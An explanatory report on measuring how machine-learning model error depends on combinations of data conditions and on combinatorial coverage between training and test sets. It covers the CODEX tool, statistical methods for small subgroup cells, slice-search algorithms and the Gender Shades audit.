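# Performance by interaction and by coverage: how model error depends on the distance between training and test data

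## What are performance by interaction and performance by coverage?

Performance by interaction and performance by coverage are two ways to break down a machine-learning model's score so that a tester can see under which conditions the model fails. Performance by interaction gives the model's accuracy for each combination of conditions in the test data, such as night with rain. Performance by coverage compares the model's accuracy with how much of the test data's content was already present in the training data. Both developed from software testing.

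An example from California shows why these measures are useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to decide whether an image contained an aircraft. They trained it on about 22,000 images of Southern California and tested it on about 10,000 images of Northern California. It classified about 93% of the test images correctly, five points short of the 98% target. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) reports that a model trained on the Northern images showed no drop in accuracy on the Southern ones. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, call the result surprising because the model that lost accuracy had twice as many training images (21,151 against 10,849).

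An accuracy of 93% on 10,000 images leaves about 700 errors, but doesn't show whether those errors have anything in common. Slides by Cody and colleagues suggest that errors might share a combination of conditions missing from one of the data sets. The Southern data included dark images and images of aircraft, but no dark images of aircraft, while the Northern data included all of these. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the Southern images covered 88% of the pairs of conditions found in the Northern images, while the Northern images covered 98% of those found in the Southern images. This is one pair of data sets and one task, so it proves little by itself, but it illustrates a kind of gap that an overall score doesn't reveal.

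### The basic terms

The *training set* is the collection of examples a model learns from, here the Southern images with their labels "plane" or "no plane". The *test set* is a separate collection that testers use to score the model. Testers commonly draw both at random from one pool, so the score measures performance on data of the same kind as the training data. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, object that real operating conditions usually differ from training conditions, so even a careful procedure of this sort leaves the important case untested.

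A *factor* is an attribute of the data that takes one of a finite set of *values*. Time of day is a factor, and night is one of its values. The tester divides continuous attributes into bins. In the aircraft study, for example, an average red level of 0.791 on a scale from 0 to 1 fell into the highest of three bins. A *t-way interaction* is a combination of values of t different factors. Cody and colleagues give the example of a drone in region A with a ground speed of 5 metres per second and no obstruction within 10 metres, which is a 3-way interaction. Without the speed, it would be a 2-way interaction. Every sample contains many interactions. A sample described by 10 factors contains 45 2-way interactions and 120 3-way interactions.

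The label can also serve as a factor. Lanus and colleagues describe a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, because the training images lacked huskies in snow and wolves in towns. Checking one factor at a time would have missed these gaps, since huskies, wolves, snow and towns each appeared in the images.

Image classifiers are harder to analyze this way, because their input is pixels, and a combination of two pixel values means nothing to a tester. Lanus and Freeman explain that *metadata*, or data about a sample such as the season, the place or the camera angle, can stand in for the features of the image. But a condition that nobody recorded cannot appear in the breakdown, even if it strongly affects the model.

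A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model meets in testing or use. It comes in two main forms, which can occur together:

- In a *covariate shift*, different inputs occur but the relation of label to input stays the same. A detector that learned mostly from daytime images and then flies at night faces a covariate shift: there are more dark images, and an aircraft is still an aircraft.
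- In a *conditional shift*, the relation of label to input changes. Suppose that a bank's model predicts defaults from income and debt. After a recession begins, borrowers with the same income and debt as before default more often, so the old prediction is wrong for an input that looks entirely familiar.

Testers can detect a covariate shift by counting which conditions occur in the data. They can detect a conditional shift this way only if they count the label as a factor and the shift produces a pairing of label and condition that never occurs in the training data.

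The words "interaction" and "coverage" have other meanings in neighbouring fields. In statistics, two factors interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, night and rain interact if each alone lowers a detector's accuracy by 5 points but together they lower it by 30. In this report, night with rain is an interaction whatever its effect on accuracy. In conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of one, the set is guaranteed to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. That rate is called coverage, and it is unrelated to which combinations of values appear in the training data.

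### The origin in software testing

Software testers began counting combinations of settings because they couldn't afford to test them all. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, describe a device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible settings. It has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, but most budgets pay for a few hundred tests. So they asked how many settings must coincide before a program fails. If the controller of a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, that fault requires two settings to coincide.

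Researchers compared 329 error reports from a large data management system under development at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center with earlier studies of other software. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls whose records gave enough detail, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. Across all the software reviewed, the most complicated failures involved between four and six parameters.

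If that holds generally, a tester can skip most of the 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, as long as every small combination appears in at least one test. A single test of the 20-input device includes 4,845 four-way combinations, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would include all 48 million. The *combinatorial coverage* of a set of tests is the share of possible combinations it contains.

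Error reports record only the failures that somebody triggered, so a fault that needs nine conditions at once could sit in a program for years without a report. The 2004 data partly address this concern. Products already in the field should have lost their simple bugs and fail in more complicated ways, but failures in the medical devices and other fielded products took fewer conditions than failures in the software under development. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency where Kuhn works, has since gone through thousands of failure reports, and NIST's *Our Research Program* still gives six variables as the maximum.

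In 2021, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues at Virginia Tech and NIST applied the method to machine learning. Their paper, *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defines a measure of how far two data sets differ in the combinations they contain, and applies it to predicting how a model trained on one will perform on the other. Earlier methods for neural networks, such as DeepGauge and DeepCT, which Cody and colleagues discuss, measure coverage within a network's internal layers. The tester therefore needs access to those layers, which a government that buys a model often lacks. Measuring coverage over the data does not require this access, but it does require information about what the model was trained on.

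### Where the analogy with software breaks down

The microwave oven fails whenever someone enters the pair of settings that triggers the fault, so one test with that pair finds it. But a learned model adjusts its weights through repeated examples, and a single training image of an aircraft in the dark may barely change its behaviour. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that recording only whether an interaction is present is too coarse for training data, and they measure *frequency coverage*, or how often each interaction appears. In their pilot study, with several classical learning algorithms on one public data set, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and extra data did not always undo the effect.

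Testing also requires repetition. A model that classifies one rainy night image correctly may fail on the next, so a tester needs many such images to estimate accuracy for that interaction reliably.

Testers must also choose which factors to count. A programmer can usually list a program's inputs and their permitted settings. For a learned model, Lanus and Freeman point out, the requirements are often implicit in the training data, and nobody may know in advance which conditions affect performance. In an experiment they describe on labelled satellite images of aircraft, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both precision (the share of the model's detections that are right) and recall (the share of real aircraft that it finds), but the satellite's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither. A coverage figure based on the wrong factors is useless even if it is calculated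 correctly.

The limit of six conditions was found in programs that people wrote, so it is not evidence that a neural network's errors depend on six factors or fewer. That evidence has to come from experiments on learned models.

### The two plots in CODEX

CODEX, the Coverage of Data Explorer, is a software tool that applies these measures to help testers map a model's *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which they have established how well the model performs. Lanus and colleagues list "plot performance by interaction" and "plot performance against coverage" among its functions. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, the page of a joint project with Virginia Tech, includes practical exercises with CODEX, and NIST's *Downloadable tools* (2024) lists it among the project's free software.

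An example with two factors shows what goes into each. Suppose a vehicle detector is trained on 10,000 images and then tested on 1,000 others.

| Interaction | Training images | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 8,000 | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Day, rain | 1,500 | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| Night, dry | 500 | 130 | 117 | 90% |
| Night, rain | 0 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 952 | 95.2% |

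The overall accuracy is 95.2%. The detector fails on most images from rainy nights, but these make up only 2% of the test set, and removing them would raise the overall accuracy only to 96.3%. If the owner used the detector on a route where half the images were from rainy nights and half from dry days, its accuracy would fall to 69%, even though neither the model nor its accuracy under any one condition had changed.

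Performance by interaction, the last column, gives one score for each combination. A plot of these scores shows a tester where the model is weak, and CODEX uses it for what its developers call model probing. Making the plot requires labelled test images with metadata but nothing from the training set, so a buyer can make one for a model whose training data are secret. The plot has no entry for a combination that is missing from the test set.

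Performance by coverage also uses the column of training images. In this example, the training set contains three of the four pairs in the test set. The 980 test images with those pairs are *covered*, and the model gets 96.3% of them right. The other 20 images, from rainy nights, are *uncovered*, and the model gets 40% of them right. CODEX also uses the plot to compare different ways of dividing data into training and test sets. Each division has a coverage value and a score, so the tester can see whether the score changes with coverage.

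The detector in the table may fail on rainy nights because it never saw one in training. It may also fail because rain at night blurs and darkens an image, in which case it might do badly even after a thousand examples. Separating the two explanations requires adding such images to the training set, training again and comparing the results.

### Three scales of distance

Coverage is a crude measure of how far test data lie from training data, since a combination is either in the training data or not. Researchers measure this distance at three scales.

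An interaction-level measure records whether, or how often, a combination of factors such as night with rain appears in the training data. The result is easy to explain to an operator, but it depends entirely on which factors and bins are chosen.

For a single sample, distance is how far a test image lies from the training images most like it. Researchers usually measure it in a compressed numerical representation of the images, where similar images lie close together, and they don't need a list of factors. This distance and the count of interactions can disagree. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 90 degrees. Many of the rotated digits counted as covered because they contained no new pair of values on the four chosen factors, but the network got only 21% of those right.

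At the scale of the whole data set, a single number measures the distance between two collections, such as all the Northern images and all the Southern ones. This number can help someone decide whether to use a model in a new region before anyone has labelled images there. Like overall accuracy, it is an average, so a small group of very unusual images can have little effect on it.

Cody and colleagues counted interactions in the California data and also measured the distance between image collections. Northern images with aircraft were unusual by both measures, but the slides do not establish whether the two measures describe the same phenomenon.

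## How is accuracy measured for each combination of attributes?

A tester groups the test samples by the combinations of attributes, or interactions, they contain and computes accuracy separately for each group. Fairness researchers call the same calculation *disaggregated evaluation* and apply it to groups of people, such as women over 80. They have also done much of the statistical work on the method.

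The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the factors, such as time of day, weather and landscape, and a measure such as accuracy, precision or recall.
2. Divide each continuous factor into bins.
3. List the t-way interactions, leaving out impossible ones.
4. For each interaction, collect every test sample that contains it and compute the score on those samples. Such a group of samples is a *cell*.
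5. Rank the cells from worst to best.

Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that some of the choices behind an accuracy figure, including binning, influence the result. In the earlier example of a vehicle detector, the model classified 125 of 150 night images correctly, or 83%. If the tester lets "night" begin an hour earlier, and this adds 100 dusk images of which the model classified 98 correctly, accuracy at night rises to 89%, although the model's predictions have not changed.

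The number of cells grows quickly as more factors are combined. With k factors of v values each, there are "k choose t" ways to pick t factors, and each choice has v<sup>t</sup> combinations of values. Ten factors of four values give 45 × 16 = 720 two-way cells, 120 × 64 = 7,680 three-way cells and 210 × 256 = 53,760 four-way cells. A test set of 10,000 images averages 625 images per two-way cell, 156 per three-way cell and 39 per four-way cell. Real data are spread much less evenly, so many cells are far smaller than average.

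### Small cells

The number of samples in each group falls quickly as attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 5,000 patients in the evaluation set, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Combining sex, four age bands and four categories of race or ethnicity gave 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients.

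Suppose a model gets 18 of 20 images in a cell right. Its measured accuracy there is 90%, but another 20 images of the same kind might easily have given 80% or 100%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The textbook formula, 0.90 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval from 0.77 to 1.03, which is absurd because accuracy cannot exceed 1. The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the observed count. For a measured accuracy p on n samples, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

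(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, this gives about 0.70 to 0.97. For 180 out of 200, it gives 0.85 to 0.93.

A small cell can still be informative if the model does badly enough. The detector got 8 of 20 rainy night images right, which gives a Wilson interval of 22% to 61%. Even the upper limit is far below the detector's overall accuracy of 95%. A cell with one error in two images has a measured accuracy of 50%, but its interval runs from 9% to 91%. Ranking cells by measured accuracy therefore puts many tiny cells at the top and bottom of the list by chance. Ranking them by the upper limit of the interval, from lowest to highest, puts rainy nights well ahead of the cell with two images.

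Some testers set a minimum size instead. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, which documents a software library for checking data sets, gives a minimum of five samples per cell for testing whether a condition is associated with a class label. Five samples are too few for estimating accuracy, because a model that gets all five right could have a true accuracy of 57%.

These intervals also assume that the samples are independent, which often isn't true of images from one flight or recordings of one person. Herlihy and colleagues reanalyzed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. A system that makes errors on one snippet will probably make errors on others from the same speaker. When the researchers averaged the errors for each speaker and treated each speaker as one sample, the confidence intervals became much wider.

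### Many tests at once

If a tester checks 720 cells at the 5% level and the model is equally accurate in all of them, on average about 36 cells will look significantly different by chance. This average assumes only that each test has a 5% false alarm rate. Overlap between cells doesn't change the average, but it makes false alarms cluster, because one unrepresentative batch of night images affects every cell that includes night.

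The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 720 tests, a cell counts as weak only if its p-value is below 0.05/720, or about 0.00007. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the cell is no different from the rest. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many more real weaknesses. For example, if a model has 95% accuracy overall and a cell has 20 images, four errors are enough to flag the cell in a single test, but seven are needed after the correction. If the model's true accuracy in that cell is 80%, the correction lowers the chance of flagging it from 59% to 9%.

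The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than the chosen rate times its rank divided by m, and flags the cells for that p-value and all those before it. If the rate is 10% and the procedure flags 40 cells, roughly four of them may be false alarms. This is usually the better choice for a tester who plans to look at the flagged images anyway.

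Another option is to split the test set in half, search for weak cells in one half and check the ten worst in the other. The correction then has to cover only ten tests, but each cell has half as many samples.

Correcting for multiple tests can change the reading of published results. For the earlier experiment on satellite images of aircraft, slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman give p-values for the effect of leaving some values of a factor out of training. They cover five factors, each for precision, recall and a combination of the two, so there are 15 tests and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0033. The p-values for landscape type and hour of day are below that threshold on all three measures. Season's p-value of 0.038 for recall would look significant in a single test, but it is above the corrected threshold, as are the p-values for image resolution. Season may well matter, but these data are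 weak evidence for it.

### Pooling across cells

Pooling improves the estimate for a small cell by using information from other cells, whereas corrections only reduce false alarms. If a model is about 90% accurate in most conditions and scores 70% on 20 images of one kind, its true accuracy on that kind is probably between 70% and 90%.

*Multilevel regression* makes this precise. It treats the true accuracies of the cells as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. In the simplest version, the estimate for a cell is a weighted average of its own score and the general mean, and the weight on its own score is

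τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of true accuracy between cells and σ² is the sampling variance of this cell's score. Suppose the mean is 90% and the cells' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. A score of 70% on 20 images gets a weight of 0.36, so the estimate is 83%. The same score on 200 images gets a weight of 0.85, and the estimate is 73%.

The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues also uses what the cells have in common. It predicts each group's score from indicators for its age band, race and sex, from clinical averages such as earlier hospital visits, and from an indicator for that exact group. The fit minimizes

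Σ (predicted score − observed score)² / σ² + λ Σ |coefficient|

Dividing by σ² gives large groups more influence, and the second sum penalizes nonzero coefficients. The regression reproduces the raw scores when λ is zero and gives every group the same average when λ is very large. The researchers choose a value in between by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest.

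Structured regression was tested by repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000 from 73,988 hospital admissions and comparing each estimate with the true value for the full set. It and two older pooling methods were much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A competing Bayesian method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

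Pooling pulls the estimates for extreme groups towards the average. In the speech data, it did this to both the group with the most errors, Black men, and the group with the fewest, white women. If a small group's true error rate is very high, pooling will make it look lower, so a tester should also look at the raw count.

### Why a weak cell doesn't reveal its cause

Even when a cell's low accuracy is reliably estimated, its cause can be hard to identify because each sample belongs to many cells. With ten factors of four values each, a detector that fails only at night will score badly in all 36 two-way cells that contain night, including "night, forest" and "night, summer". The cause is even harder to identify when factors are correlated. If most of the night images came from one camera, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the darkness or the camera caused the errors.

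A pair can also be weak simply because each of its parts is weak. A regression can check for this. Let *night* be 1 for night images and 0 for day images, and let *rain* work the same way. The tester fits two models:

- accuracy = a + b × night + c × rain
- accuracy = a + b × night + c × rain + d × night × rain

The vehicle detector scored 98% on dry days, 94% on rainy days and 90% on dry nights. Rain lowers accuracy by 4 points and night lowers it by 8, so without the product term the model predicts 86% for rainy nights. The actual score was 40%. The product term's coefficient, d, is the difference of −46 points, which is the drop beyond the separate effects of rain and night. A *goodness-of-fit test* then shows whether adding the product term improves the fit by more than chance would.

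If d is near zero, improving the model's performance at night and improving it in rain should together fix its performance on rainy nights. If d is large, the developer probably needs images of rainy nights in particular.

Herlihy and colleagues ran such tests on the speech data, with race and gender as the factors. When they treated all 4,282 snippets as independent, they found strong evidence for a product term. When they counted speakers instead, race and gender each still mattered, but the evidence for a product term disappeared. They concluded that the data supported separate, additive effects, but noted that 105 speakers are too few to rule out a product term.

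The answer can also depend on the scale. Analysts often model right-or-wrong outcomes with *logistic regression*, in which separate effects multiply the odds of an error instead of adding to the error rate. For the vehicle detector, the prediction for rainy nights is then 74% instead of 86%. Both are far above 40%, so the choice of scale makes little difference here, but it does matter in the best-known study of this kind.

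### Gender Shades

The best-known example of performance by interaction comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which used photographs of politicians to test three commercial services that classified faces as male or female. The services came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that existing test sets hid errors on women with darker skin. In one US government benchmark, such women made up 22 of the 500 people (4.4%).

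Gender Shades uses its own test set, built from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker. Combining skin type with gender gave four groups of about 270 to 385 people. The researchers ran the tests in April and May 2017.

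The table gives their error rates. An added column gives the rate we would expect for darker-skinned women, based on the other three groups, if the effects of skin type and gender added together.

| Service | All | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Additive prediction for darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 5.9% |
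| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% |

All three services did far worse on darker-skinned women than the separate effects of skin type and gender would predict. Face++ is the clearest case. Its error rate was under 1% for men of either skin type but 34.5% for darker-skinned women, which nobody could have inferred from its results on men. The groups were large enough that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The Wilson interval for IBM's error rate on darker-skinned women runs from 29% to 41%.

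IBM's result reverses on the odds scale. IBM made about one error on 385 lighter-skinned men, so the odds of error for the other groups are many times higher. Multiplying those ratios gives a predicted error rate of about 78% for darker-skinned women, much higher than the actual 34.7%. A logistic regression would therefore give IBM's product term the opposite sign from the one on the additive scale. For Face++, both scales show a special weakness on darker-skinned women. The additive scale seems better when the concern is how many people a system gets wrong, but an analyst should say which scale a claim about combinations depends on.

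The cause of the errors in this study is hard to identify because skin type and image quality both varied by country. Every Senegalese member had darker skin, every Icelandic member had lighter skin, and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This is good evidence that image quality doesn't explain all of the errors. It is weaker evidence that the service is accurate for lighter-skinned women, since there were only about 27 of them, and no errors on 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of 12%. The researchers add that darker skin itself may not be the cause, since it may be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that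 were rare in the training data. None of the companies had described their training data.

In August 2018 researchers tested the services again on the same portraits. All three companies had released new versions, and the gap in error rate between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which weren't in the original study, did worse, misclassifying 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women respectively. The companies in the first audit knew what it had measured, so they may have concentrated on those four groups, but they didn't have the portraits to train on.

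More recent criticism concerns the gender categories themselves. *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Silva and Valença, 2026), a qualitative audit with no new error rates, reports that Google has removed gender labels from its image service and criticizes how Amazon and Face++ handle non-binary people. Results broken down only into "male" and "female" can't show how a service treats people who are neither.

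### Automatic searches for weak subgroups

*Gender Shades* measured accuracy for four subgroups chosen in advance. With ten factors of four values each, there are 5<sup>10</sup> − 1, or about 9.8 million, possible subgroups, because a subgroup can fix one or more factors and leave the others open. That is too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have written algorithms to search them. They usually call a subgroup a *slice*.

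SliceFinder starts with single conditions such as "night" and adds more conditions only where it has not yet found a large and statistically significant weakness. This keeps its results short, but if "night" qualifies, the results omit rainy nights even if they are much worse. DivExplorer lists every slice above a minimum size and compares each slice's error rate with the overall rate.

SliceLine searches for the slices with the highest scores, where a high score reflects both a high average error and many samples. It avoids checking every slice by using the fact that adding a condition can only remove samples, so a narrower slice cannot contain more samples or more errors than the broader one it came from.

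For example, suppose a tester wants slices with at least 50 images and an error rate of at least 20%. If "night, rain" has only 20 images, the algorithm can skip every slice that adds a third condition to it. If "day, forest" has 600 images and 8 errors, any narrower slice with at least 50 images has an error rate of at most 16%, so the algorithm can skip all the narrower slices. If "day, forest" had 12 errors, the algorithm couldn't skip them. The overall error rate would be only 2%, but all 12 errors might fall in one group of 50 images, giving that group an error rate of 24%. The search can therefore discard millions of slices without missing any that meet the tester's conditions. SliceLine uses the same reasoning to work out the highest score that any narrower slice could reach.

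The minimum size also excludes small slices, so a catastrophic weakness in 20 images goes unreported if the limit is 50. The worst of several million slices will look bad partly by chance, so the tester should confirm the result on fresh data.

This kind of search cannot find a weakness along a factor that nobody recorded. Suppose a detector gets 95% of clear images right but only 50% of images taken through a dirty lens, which make up 5% of the total. If the dirty-lens images are spread evenly over times of day, weather and landscapes, accuracy is about 93% in every cell, so no slice looks weak. If they come from a camera used mainly at one airfield, that airfield will show up as the weak slice, and someone will still have to look at the images to discover the dirt. Clustering the misclassified images by visual similarity may group the dirty-lens images together without any metadata, but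 a person must then work out what they have in common.

### Does a gap mean the model is at fault?

A model can be less accurate in one group because the cases in that group are harder. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this can happen even to the best possible model with unlimited, representative data.

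Suppose that no model could get more than 99% of sharp images right, or more than 75% of blurred ones, because blur destroys information. If 90% of day images are sharp but only 40% of night images are, the best possible model will score 96.6% by day and 84.6% at night. Training cannot remove this 12-point gap, because it comes from the larger share of blurred images at night.

To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues propose weighting all the test images so that their mix of sharp and blurred matches the mix at night, then comparing accuracy on the weighted set with accuracy at night. Here both are 84.6%, so blur explains the gap. If accuracy were still lower at night, something else about night would have to be involved.

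The right variable to hold constant depends on how the groups differ. Weighting by the inputs works for a covariate shift, as in this example. If the groups differ only in how common each label is, the tester should weight by the label instead, but this works only if the model doesn't receive the group as an input. In the researchers' tests on US census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial groups in predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, but less of the gap in predicting who had public health insurance.

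The weighted comparison can fail to reveal that a model is bad, a serious weakness that the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a detector gets only 55% of blurred images right because its training data included few of them. It scores 72.6% both at night and on the weighted set, so blur again explains the whole gap between day and night. But a better model would have scored 84.6%. The comparison doesn't show whether the model handles blur as well as it could.

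If annotators discard night images in which they can't make out an aircraft, the remaining images are the easy ones, and measured accuracy at night will be too high. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that with such selection, neither the plain nor the weighted breakdown can be trusted without explicit assumptions about how the samples were chosen.

This objection is right about blame, but it matters less for deciding where to use a model. Someone who relies on the vehicle detector on a rainy night faces a 60% error rate whether the cause is poor training or poor visibility. Herlihy and colleagues similarly argue that a harmless-looking explanation such as bad audio does not lessen the harm, but does suggest a remedy, in that case software that removes noise.

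Comparing models can help show whether the images or the model caused the errors, because a score that one model reaches on a set of images is possible for others too. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's service misclassified 12.0% of the darker-skinned men, while Face++ misclassified 0.7% of the same men, so the portraits cannot have been too hard. The 2018 results support the same conclusion for darker-skinned women, since the new versions made far fewer errors on the same faces. When every available model fails on a cell, the cause remains uncertain, because the images may be too poor for any model, or all the developers may have had too few images of that group to train on.

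## How are missing combinations in training data measured?

*Combinatorial coverage* (CC) is the share of all valid t-way interactions that appear at least once in a data set. "Valid" leaves out impossible combinations, such as snow at 35 °C. As a formula,

CC<sub>t</sub>(D) = |D<sub>t</sub>| / |U<sub>t</sub>|

where D<sub>t</sub> is the set of t-way interactions in data set D, U<sub>t</sub> is the set of all valid ones, and the bars mean "the number of". An interaction that appears a thousand times still counts once.

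Lanus and Freeman illustrate this with four animals and three factors that have two values each:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

The three factors form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 12 possible 2-way interactions. The table contains 10 of them, which gives a CC of 0.83. The missing two are hair without live birth and ocean without live birth. Adding an echidna, which has hair and lays eggs, and a sea turtle, which lives in the ocean and lays eggs, would cover both.

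Software testers also use a stricter measure, the share of factor pairs for which every combination of values appears. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei) applies it to four tests of a program with four on-off settings. All four combinations appear for only two of the six pairs of settings, so coverage is 33%. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) counts individual combinations in the same four tests and finds 19 of 24, or 79%, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without its definition. For the animals, the stricter measure gives 33% instead of 83%, because only hair and habitat occur in all four combinations.

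### Comparing two data sets

CC compares a data set with everything that could occur. *Set difference combinatorial coverage* (SDCC), which Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced for machine learning, compares it with another data set:

SDCC<sub>t</sub>(A \ B) = |A<sub>t</sub> \ B<sub>t</sub>| / |A<sub>t</sub>|

The numerator is the number of interactions in A but not in B. SDCC is 0 if B contains every interaction in A, and 1 if B contains none of them.

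Suppose the four animals are the training set, and the test set is a sea turtle (no hair, no live birth, ocean) and a bear (hair, live birth, woods). The two test animals have three 2-way interactions each and share none, so the test set has six. The training set lacks only one of the six, ocean without live birth, so SDCC(test \ training) is 1/6, or 0.17. The test set lacks five of the training set's ten interactions, so SDCC(training \ test) is 0.50.

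SDCC(test \ training) measures how much of the test set's content was new to the model, while SDCC(training \ test) measures how much of the training set's content goes untested, which is half in this example. The model could classify the turtle and the bear correctly and still fail on every animal that gives birth in the ocean.

In the California aircraft data, SDCC(North \ South) is 0.12 and SDCC(South \ North) is 0.02. A symmetric measure would not show this difference. Kuhn and colleagues also describe one such measure, *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of interactions the two sets share divided by the number found in at least one of them. For the animals, it is 5/11, or 0.45, in either order.

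SDCC also depends on the size of the data sets. Adding samples to the test set can lower SDCC(training \ test) but never raise it, so a small test set looks narrow even if it came from the same pool as the training set. To compare how narrow two test sets are, a tester should first draw the same number of samples from each.

The notation varies between papers, so it is easy to confuse which set is being checked for interactions missing from the other. Lanus and Freeman write SDCC(A \ B) for the share of A that is missing from B. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023), Cody and Freeman write SDCC(D<sub>B</sub>, D<sub>A</sub>) for the share of B that is missing from A. They introduce it with B as the test data, but their experiments measure the share of the training data that is missing from the test data. *Active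 Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses U for unlabelled data and L for labelled data, and measures the interactions in U that are missing from L. The safest way to read any of these figures is to check which set's interactions are in the denominator.

### From data sets to single samples

SDCC counts kinds of interaction, regardless of how many samples contain them. If the test set had 99 bears and one sea turtle, SDCC(test \ training) would be 0.17, and 1% of the samples would be uncovered. With 99 sea turtles and one bear, SDCC would still be 0.17, but 99% of the samples would be uncovered.

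Smaller differences of the same kind occur in real experiments. Cody and colleagues compared rotated handwritten digits with upright ones, using 10,000 digits at each angle. SDCC(rotated \ upright) was 0.07 at both 15 and 60 degrees, but the missing interactions affected 161 images at 15 degrees and 2,126 at 60 degrees. They also compared two training sets for a test on 30,000 digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The first contained digits rotated by 15 degrees, and the second a mixture of digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. SDCC(test \ training) was almost the same for both, at 0.078 and 0.070, but the first left 1,337 test images uncovered and the second left 232.

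One weakness of sorting samples into covered and uncovered is that a single missing interaction makes a sample uncovered. If each of the 45 pairs in a sample with 10 factors had an independent 1% chance of being missing from the training set, 36% of samples would be uncovered. With the same chance for each of the 120 3-way interactions, 70% would be uncovered. Real gaps tend to fall in the same samples, which lowers these percentages, but with enough factors nearly every sample becomes uncovered and the label stops being useful. Counting the missing interactions in each sample keeps more information, because it distinguishes a sample with one new pair out of 45 from a much less familiar sample with 20.

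### Which factors, and does the label count?

The choice of factors determines which differences a coverage measure can register at all. Cody and colleagues described each digit by four factors:

- its label, from 0 to 9
- whether the digit has a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do
- its average pixel value, in four bins
- its region on a map of the images that a neural network had learned, with 25 regions

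Turning a digit on its side doesn't change its label or its loop, and hardly changes its average pixel value. Without the map, the rotated and upright digits would have looked almost the same on these measures.

A factor with many values also has more influence on measured coverage. The label determines whether there is a loop, so only 10 of the 20 pairs of label and loop are possible. That leaves 458 possible pairs across all factors, and 400 of them involve a region of the map, so coverage in this study mostly measures which regions the digits fall in.

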